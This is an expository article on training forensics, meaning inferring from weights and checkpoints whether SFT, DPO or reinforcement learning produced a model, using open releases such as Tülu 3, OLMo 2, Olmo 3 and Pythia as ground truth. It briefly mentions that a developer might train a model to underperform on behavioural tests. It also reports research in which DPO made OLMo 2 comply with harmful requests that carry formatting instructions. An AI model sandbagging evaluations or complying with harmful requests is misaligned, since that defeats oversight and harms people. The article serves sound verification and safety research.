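# Open model families with released post-training checkpoints as ground truth for training forensics

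## Post-training stages and the question forensics asks

Training forensics means examining a language model to infer how its developer trained it. The evidence can be the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) or its outputs. Most developers keep their training details private, so outsiders usually can't check what they infer. A few developers publish their data and code, along with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of each training stage. Researchers can check their inferences against these releases, provided they know what the stages are and what each one does to a model.

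### From base model to finished model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large text collection, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, calendar facts and other stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from that same base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

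Post-training is all the training a developer applies to a base model after pretraining to make it follow instructions, reason or act. A base model and every checkpoint descended from it form a lineage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents one lineage with three post-training methods applied in sequence and a public checkpoint after each.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given example answers. The data are prompts paired with answers worth imitating. Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts, from school arithmetic to requests the model ought to refuse, and other language models wrote many of the answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimises

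$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. It is the same as the pretraining loss, except that developers mask the prompt so only the answer tokens count.

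The model's behaviour changes quickly. In a small exercise from Lambert, a one-billion-parameter base model rambles and repeats the prompt at step zero, but after a few hundred updates it answers concisely and stops. The resulting checkpoint keeps to the question-and-answer format. All the answers in the data were chosen before training began, and the loss does not mark any of them as bad.

### Preference training and DPO

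Preference training adds that negative signal. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training pursues this objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

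Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the checkpoint this stage started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A large value keeps the model near its starting point, even when moving further would increase the reward.

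Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a reward model and without generating answers during training. The derivation is short. The policy that maximises the objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference of their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs. Write $s_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive when the model in training finds that answer likelier than the reference model does. Then

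$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s_\theta(y_c)-s_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does. The loss depends only on this difference, and Lambert notes that in practice both answers can become less likely, with the rejected one falling further.

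For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues assembled 271,409 preference pairs. Several models, sometimes including the SFT checkpoint itself, answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Their final runs used a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer, so the stage label "DPO" covers more than one formula. They chose DPO largely because it required less compute. In a controlled comparison, reinforcement learning against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

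### RLVR, PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) returns to the KL-regularised objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Each prompt comes with a way to check the answer, which may be a known result for a mathematics problem, unit tests for a program, or a rule such as "exactly three paragraphs" for an instruction. Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 such prompts and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model trains on text it generates itself. It samples answers, the checker scores them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. The cycle then repeats, often over the same prompts.

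Turning scores into updates is the job of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and two of them recur in the open releases. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers also use for RLHF, maximises for each token

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the answer, so $\rho_t$ measures how much the token's probability has changed since then. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. To estimate the expected outcome, PPO trains an additional network, the value function, that predicts the reward from each point in the answer. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to within $\varepsilon$ of 1. With the Tülu 3 setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive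 advantage contributes no further gradient from that batch once its probability has risen by more than 20%.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

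In practice, training often differs from the formulas. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty, and that PPO and GRPO often run with a single update per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect. The two algorithms then differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. A forensic test would probably have much less evidence for telling PPO from GRPO than for telling either from SFT.

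Developers do not always follow the order SFT, DPO, RLVR. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, which is now called RL-Zero. For DeepSeek-R1, it used SFT on filtered samples from an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT on about 800,000 examples drawn largely from the new checkpoint's answers, and then more reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 finish with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a stage outside these three categories that merges the skills of specialised models into one.

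### The forensic question

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model and $\theta_1$ those of the later checkpoint. The forensic question is which training method produced the change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, given both models. An answer is correct if it matches the stage label, which is the developer's documented statement of the method. The investigator is assumed to know the starting model; tracing an unfamiliar checkpoint to its ancestor is a different problem. The question is clearest when a single stage separates the two models. If several stages separate them, as with a base model and a finished one, an investigator without the intermediate checkpoints sees only their combined effect and has to ask which methods contributed.

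Identifying the data a developer used is a separate problem from identifying the training method, because one prompt can serve several methods. More than 116,000 of the Tülu 3 preference pairs reuse prompts from the SFT stage, so proof that a developer trained on such a prompt would not show which method the developer used. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for the data problem, trains models from the open Olmo 3 family with SFT, DPO and GRPO. The method is given, and the task is to determine whether particular data was in the training set.

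Capability is also a poor guide to the training method. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR, so DPO produced a larger gain than RLVR. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% both before and after RLVR, so its GSM8K scores would not have revealed that stage. Style can falsely suggest reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a small model on the written reasoning of a larger one that went through reinforcement learning. The small model then reasons at length in much the same way, though its correct label is still SFT.

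### Why anyone would ask

One reason is policy. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which some training methods prove riskier than others and states want assurance that their rivals avoid them. They propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with an auxiliary processor that issues verifiable records of each computation. A state could use these records to show which techniques it had used, and the chips could also block a risky kind of training beyond some limit on computing power. Forensics would need no special hardware, but it would have to infer the techniques from the finished weights instead of reading them from a record.

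Petrie and colleagues caution that, by either route, simply establishing that a model underwent reinforcement learning "may not be very useful". They hope later research will connect safety properties to particular training methods. For now, they consider behavioural tests a more useful way to assess a model, though they grant that a developer might train a model to underperform on them.

The reason for caution has grown stronger since, because reinforcement learning is now an ordinary part of building a leading model and a bare "yes" would single out almost no developers. A rule would more plausibly limit how much reinforcement learning a developer may do, or on what kinds of task, and a yes-or-no detector cannot settle either point. The yes-or-no answer is still useful for checking a developer's claim. Lambert lists SFT as the only form of post-training for K2-V2, an open model from the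 group LLM360. If a regulator or treaty partner received a similar declaration about a model whose training data and logs were private, evidence of reinforcement learning in the weights would show that the declaration was false. Checking a declared recipe is a narrower task than reconstructing an unknown one, and probably the more realistic use.

### Ground truth and error

Building a forensic method requires ground truth, meaning cases with known answers. Here, a case consists of the weights before a stage, the weights after it, and a stage label supported by published data and code, so that a sceptic could rerun the stage.

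Proprietary models supply none of these. Their developers withhold the weights, so outsiders cannot compare checkpoints from before and after a training stage, and Lambert observes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. An investigator could still test such a model's outputs, but nobody outside the company could verify the result. Publishing the final weights supplies only part of what is needed. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released its post-training data, including the models with downloadable weights.

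A procedure that takes measurements of a checkpoint and returns a label is a classifier. Suppose the label is whether a stage involved reinforcement learning. A false positive is a flagged stage that did not involve it, which in a treaty setting means a false accusation. A false negative is an unflagged stage that did, which means an undetected breach. How reliable a flag is also depends on how common breaches are. For example, if 20 of 200 declared SFT stages secretly involved reinforcement learning, a classifier that misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 180 raises 25 flags, 9 of them false.

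Null results need particular care, because a measurement can miss a real change. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detects SFT in a model's activations but not GRPO, and states that this failure does not measure the size of GRPO's footprint.

Many classifiers return a probability instead of a bare label, and they are well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, of all the stages to which a well-calibrated classifier gives an 80% chance of reinforcement learning, about 80% did involve it. A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it is right nine times in ten but reports 99% confidence every time. That figure would mislead an inspector deciding whether to act on one flagged model. Researchers in this field also speak of calibrating a measurement against run-to-run noise, which means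 finding out how much it varies when they repeat the same training with a different random seed.

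## Open releases that publish every post-training stage

Most of the public cases with known answers come from one organisation. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how chat models respond to dialect, using 10 lineages with every post-training stage public and consecutive checkpoints one stage apart. Nine of the 10 come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle: four sizes of OLMo 2, two of Olmo 3, one of Tülu 3 and two of the older Tülu 2. The tenth, Zephyr, comes from the company Hugging Face. Researchers who test a forensic method on these lineages are therefore testing it mainly on one team's data, code and habits.

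A release that includes a base model and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR provides three forensic cases, one for each stage. The releases differ in how many cases they contain and in what stays constant across cases.

### Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 released a checkpoint for each size after SFT, DPO and RLVR, nine in total. Lambert and colleagues also published the SFT data, a separate set of preference pairs for each size, the RLVR prompts and the training code. Meta has not published its pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can check what the base models had already been trained on.

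The intermediate checkpoints reveal changes that partly cancel out. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. An investigator with only the first and last of these checkpoints would see a gain of 3.9 points but miss the drop after DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the quality of chat answers, DPO raised the score from 30.4 to 49.8, and RLVR added less than two points.

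The RLVR stage repeatedly samples responses, checks them and updates the model with PPO. It starts from the DPO checkpoint, which is also the frozen reference model. Ai2 initialized PPO's value function from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which it released with the checkpoints. The prompts mix school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints.

The released checkpoint contains only the language model, without the checker or value function, so an investigator must look for evidence of RLVR in the accumulated changes to the weights.

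Tülu 3.1, released in early 2025, repeats only this last stage, at 8 billion parameters and with GRPO instead of PPO. It starts from the same DPO checkpoint as the original, so subtracting that checkpoint's weights from those of each final model shows how PPO and GRPO each changed them. Developers seldom release two versions of the same stage, so this comparison is rarely possible with public models.

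However, the pair doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because Ai2 also retuned the training settings when it changed the algorithm, and it released only one run of each. Differences between the two weight changes could therefore come from the settings or from run-to-run variation. The pair is better suited to ruling out a proposed PPO signature than to establishing one. A proposed signature is ruled out if the GRPO model has it too.

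### OLMo 2

OLMo 2 fills the main gap in Tülu 3, which is that Llama's pretraining data is undisclosed. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Ai2's own base models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2 also has a 1-billion-parameter version. The release includes the full pretraining data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2 supplies 12 cases, with three post-training stages at each of four sizes.

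Walsh and colleagues favoured permissively licensed data and extended RLVR from one round to several, two changes to the recipe that matter for comparisons with Tülu 3. The step from the DPO checkpoint to the finished model can therefore contain more than one reinforcement learning run, even though it has a single label.

The open pretraining data also shows that the line between base and post-trained models has blurred. Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 base models in two stages. The second, shorter stage, often called mid-training, drew on a pool that included 17 billion tokens of instruction data and the training questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. An OLMo 2 base model may therefore have been trained on questions and answers before SFT began, and SFT might change it less than it would change a model trained only on ordinary web text. Investigators can examine this in OLMo 2 but can only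 guess about Llama 3.1, because its pretraining data is not public.

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the richest of these releases for forensic work, because several training paths branch from one base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and three kinds of descendant. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter lineage looks like this:

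```
Base
├── Think SFT
│   ├── Think DPO ── Think (RLVR)
│   └── Instruct SFT ── Instruct DPO ── Instruct (RLVR)
└── RL-Zero: maths, code, instruction following, general chat, mix
```

The Instruct branch starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model. Ettinger and colleagues found that this improved the Instruct model's average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Subtracting the base model from Instruct SFT therefore gives the combined effect of two SFT stages, one that taught long reasoning and one that taught concise answers without it. Isolating the second stage requires subtracting Think SFT, which is itself a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates.

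The most useful comparison in Olmo 3 is between Think SFT and the RL-Zero models, which start from the same base weights but are trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, respectively. In the usual sequence, RLVR starts from a model that has already gone through SFT and DPO, so a test for the training method might instead detect the different starting point. The Olmo 3 comparison removes that problem, but the data and the amount of training still differ greatly. Think SFT used more than two million examples, while the mathematics run of RL-Zero used about 13,300 prompts.

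Researchers can also compare the RL-Zero runs with one another, since the runs share a base model and an algorithm but train on different tasks. If a classifier recognised the mathematics run as reinforcement learning but missed the chat run, it would probably be detecting mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues list five runs, including one that mixes all the domains. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes four series of checkpoints, one for each single domain. Researchers can use a series to follow a measurement as training proceeds instead of seeing only its final value.

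Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and written reasoning in the RL-Zero base model's mid-training, so the model was trained on both before reinforcement learning began. To check whether test questions had also leaked into the training data, Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell, which suggests that the questions had not leaked. A model trained with random rewards could also be a useful control for forensics, because it has undergone reinforcement learning without becoming more capable, and a detector that relied on signs of improvement would miss it.

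With Olmo 3.1, announced in December 2025, Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning run for its original 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Because the starting checkpoint, data and algorithm are the same, researchers can study how a measurement changes with more reinforcement learning. Ai2 also released newer RL-Zero models for mathematics and code from longer runs.

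All the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 uses a modified GRPO that Ettinger and colleagues call OlmoRL. It has no KL penalty, and its advantage omits the division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Two stages labelled "GRPO" can follow different formulas. The standard formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ettinger and colleagues dropped this division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. They also skipped groups in which every answer earns the same reward. If one answer in four is right, their formula gives it an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, compared with about 1.7 and −0.6 under the standard formula.

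The label "RLVR" is similarly broad. About a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts for the Think models are general chat, and a language model scores each answer to those prompts between 0 and 1. A forensic method meant to detect verifiable rewards specifically would have to account for this mixture.

### Instella-MoE and other suites

Ai2 is no longer the only source of a full sequence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model that the chipmaker AMD released in September 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, a router chooses six of 64 small networks, called experts, for each token, and these run along with two that are always active. The model therefore uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters on any one token. AMD released six checkpoints: three from successive parts of pretraining, then SFT, DPO and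 the final Think model.

Instella-MoE's preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts come from Ai2's Olmo 3 data, as does most of its SFT data. Comparing it with Olmo 3 therefore helps test whether a pattern depends on the model's architecture. If the same trace appears after DPO in both families, it can't be due to an oddity of Ai2's architecture, but it could still be due to one in Ai2's data.

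Differences in learning rate are another possible confound. In the published settings, the peak learning rate, which governs the size of each update, was $10^{-4}$ for SFT, $8\times10^{-8}$ for DPO and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. The SFT value is 1,250 times the DPO value, so a classifier could probably tell the stages apart by how far the weights moved, without detecting anything specific to the training method.

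A setting unrelated to the training objective can also leave a large trace in a mixture-of-experts model. During pretraining, AMD used two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts. In two otherwise identical DPO runs, the router's first choice of expert changed for 54% of tokens with these mechanisms on and 5% with them off. AMD used the configuration with them off because leaving them on had lowered the model's accuracy.

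In the final stage, AMD first trained a specialist model by applying GRPO to the DPO checkpoint for 1,400 steps on instruction-following prompts. It then used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that its teachers assign to them. The specialist was the teacher for instruction following, and the frozen DPO model was the teacher for everything else. Liu and colleagues describe this as a way to add the specialist's gains to the DPO model, which suggests that the released Think weights may have reached their final state through distillation, with GRPO applied only to one of the teachers. The specialist is not among the six released checkpoints, so outsiders cannot separate the two operations without rerunning them.

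Other suites have shorter sequences of checkpoints. AMD's earlier 3-billion-parameter family, *Instella* (2025), includes base, SFT, long-context and reasoning models. OLMoE, an older mixture-of-experts model from Ai2, has base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracks individual neurons through 43 OLMoE checkpoints and the six from Instella-MoE. Most of the OLMoE checkpoints are from before post-training.

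EvoLM, an academic project from 2025, trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, taking them through pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. It varied the amount of training at each stage and released the models and data. An industrial release usually offers one recipe at each size, so its users cannot tell whether a measurement reflects the training method or the amount of training. Comparing EvoLM's models can separate the two, though the models are small and the training sequence has no DPO stage.

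The table compares the main releases and counts only the final checkpoint of each post-training run.

| Release | Parameters | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts | Post-trained checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 939,344 | 271,409 (8B) | 29,946 | 10 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | adapted from Tülu 3 | about 378,000 (7B) | several rounds | 12 |
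| Olmo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | 2,268,468 (7B) | 200,000 | 104,869 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B, 32B | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 | 6 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | none | none | about 13,300 (maths) | 7 |
| Instella-MoE | 16B (2.8B active) | about 2.9 million | 150,000 | about 29,800 | 3 |

### Who still publishes them

As of late 2026, Ai2 and AMD are the clearest examples of developers that still release the whole training process. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 began a week of four open releases with Olmicro, a suite of small language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. But Olmicro is mainly for studying how capabilities develop, and it does not replace Olmo 3 as a record of successive post-training methods.

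Developers of the strongest downloadable models usually release much less. Liu and colleagues list GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among recent open-weight systems, and observe that the pretraining data and complete recipes for most such releases are undisclosed or only partly documented. Some releases also omit the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is the case for Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot calculate how post-training changed its weights.

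### What released data adds

Researchers can compare checkpoints to see whether a post-training stage changed a model. They can then use the training data to look for the cause and the recipe to test it. The interpretability company Goodfire did all three with OLMo 2 7B.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares how the SFT and DPO checkpoints respond to harmful requests that include an instruction about form, such as a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT checkpoint tends to refuse these prompts, while the DPO checkpoint is much more likely to comply. Both refuse without the added instruction, so a safety test made up of plain harmful requests could have missed the change. The researchers measured it on 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 100 answers to each, and found a stronger effect in the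 32-billion-parameter model.

To find the cause, they generated 150 prompts that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint complied with. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. They then averaged these differences into a single vector, which they called a probe. Adding the probe to the SFT checkpoint's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, but again only when the formatting instruction was present.

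They then calculated a similar vector for each of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's. They ranked the pairs by how closely these vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe, measured by cosine similarity. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with an objectionable request that the rejected answer refused, so DPO had been directly rewarding the behaviour.

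To test whether the highest-ranked pairs caused the harmful answers, Goodfire edited the data and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63% compared with a rerun on the original data. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the output of the four worst reduced the rate of harmful answers by 84%.

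The probe also outperformed rankings from a language model judge and from gradient-based estimates of each pair's influence, although both alternatives did better when Goodfire edited only a small number of pairs. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $500 with the judge, and $320 with the gradient method.

These reruns are strong evidence about the data, but they don't show that anyone could have recognised DPO from the change, because the researchers knew the method from the start. Forensic researchers can still use the same design, forming an explanation from measurements on the released checkpoints and then testing it with a rerun in which one thing is changed.

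Goodfire later used Olmo 3's preference data to predict which behaviours DPO would strengthen, before any full training run (Ai2, 2026). Its researchers traced part of an increase in harmful compliance to individual preference pairs. They also found an unexpected change: the model became more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Such side effects could help identify a dataset, but they would be a poor guide to the training method, since the same method would produce different ones with other data.

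Released data also lets outsiders build comparisons that the developers did not publish. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint from the development of Olmo 3, with an average benchmark score of 70.3, and trained it further in two ways. More SFT on the chosen answers from the preference data lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on both the chosen and rejected answers raised it to 72.9. A researcher who repeated this experiment could examine two checkpoints that differ mainly in training method, because the starting weights and chosen answers were the same.

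The cost of such experiments varies widely. Extending Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that single run would cost roughly $226,000. A DPO stage on a small model is far cheaper, and most reruns by outside researchers have been of this kind.

Kou and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B from its released SFT checkpoint with added preference pairs that rewarded answers in the user's own dialect. An effect on dialect features that were not in those pairs appeared only at the largest dose, 60,000 pairs, or a third of the training data. In four runs at that dose, the gain over a matched control was 0.090 in one run and between 0.023 and 0.030 in the other three, on a scale where 1 means that the replies differ as much as the users' own dialects do. Ai2 released a single DPO checkpoint at this size,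 which is not enough to measure this variation between runs.

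## Pythia, base-and-instruct pairs and how far labels can be trusted

The releases from Ai2 and AMD provide positive examples, in which a known post-training method changed the weights. A forensic method also needs negative examples, in which the weights changed without any post-training, and an estimate of how much two runs of the same recipe differ. Pythia, a suite of base models from the research group EleutherAI, can provide both.

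### Pythia and its repeated seeds

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each of eight sizes twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. They also published a script that recovers the contents of every batch, so a researcher can look up which text a model was trained on between any two checkpoints.

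Pythia has no official post-training stages. If a classifier is given two checkpoints from one run as the before and after of an unknown stage, the correct answer is "no post-training", and a report of SFT or reinforcement learning is a false positive. Each 1,000-step interval covers about 2.1 billion tokens. The learning rate peaks at $10^{-3}$ in the 70-million-parameter model and $1.2\times10^{-4}$ in the two largest, then declines, so a researcher can check whether the false positives cluster where the updates are small.

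These negatives are probably harder for an SFT detector than for a reinforcement learning detector. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a member of the Olmo 3 team says SFT on code is very similar to pretraining, apart from settings such as the learning rate and the use of a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Reinforcement learning has a different objective. A detector could therefore pass every Pythia test and still mistake SFT for reinforcement learning, which is the error that matters most when checking a declared recipe.

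Biderman and colleagues also retrained models over the last 7% and the last 21% of pretraining with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, which reduced measured gender bias on a targeted benchmark. These models are a useful control for behavioural tests because an investigator could mistake their lower bias for a sign of preference training, when only the pretraining text had changed.

If all the negatives come from Pythia and all the positives from newer families, a classifier could score well just by recognising Pythia. Even the number format can identify it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that EleutherAI trained the suite in mixed precision with FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more fraction bits than the bfloat16 common in later releases, so small updates round differently. Pretraining checkpoints from OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 make fairer negatives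 for the post-trained models in those families.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary variation between training runs. It adds nine more runs for each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs use the same data, code and settings and differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints.

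Models trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy but often gave different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. Because models from the same recipe can disagree this much, a difference in particular answers is weak evidence of a difference in training.

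Other measurements vary much less between seeds. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, correlated the probabilities that models assign to words with simple statistics such as word frequency. They covered 1,418 model instances, including the PolyPythias, and in most cases the curves for different seeds nearly coincided. Each forensic threshold therefore needs an estimate of the ordinary variation in the measurement it will be applied to. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, checked for such variation by repeating their analysis of how attention develops in the 14-million-parameter model on all of its random seeds.

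Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten 410-million-parameter runs, both with sudden spikes in training loss. Someone who picked four of those runs at random would miss both outliers a third of the time, and would then set the threshold too tight.

A rerun band is the spread of a measurement when a developer repeats one training stage with different seeds. The PolyPythias do not provide one for post-training because their runs begin from different random weights, while reruns of a post-training stage begin from the same checkpoint and could vary much less.

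### Post-trained versions of Pythia

Several groups have post-trained Pythia themselves, some with controls that the industrial releases lack. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. They ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO with four random seeds at each size and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ throughout, and they released the trained checkpoints and code. Because the stages share a learning rate, a classifier cannot tell SFT from PPO by learning rate alone. The repeated seeds give a direct estimate of how much reruns vary.

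*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports a cleaner comparison of DPO with PPO. At each of three Pythia sizes, it applies both methods separately to the same SFT checkpoint, using the same set of about 100,000 human preference examples. DPO trains on the pairs directly, while PPO uses a reward model trained on them, which ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

The broadest collection is Archangel, from Contextual AI. Its 56 models were made by applying eight alignment methods to base models of seven sizes, from 1 to 30 billion parameters, using the same three public feedback datasets. The methods include DPO and the company's own KTO, which does not need paired preferences. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), which adopts the project's hyperparameters, reports one learning rate and one optimizer for all its models. It also leaves out Pythia 12B because that model had performed poorly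 under a wide range of alignment methods. This matters when collecting positive examples, since a stage label can be accurate even when the training barely worked.

Archangel's "PPO" label can also mislead. *Unified Preference Optimization* lists the method as oPPO, an offline variant that learns from fixed feedback data, whereas standard PPO trains on answers the model has just generated. A detector for training on the model's own answers should not flag the offline variant, but a researcher who relied on the label would count that as a false negative.

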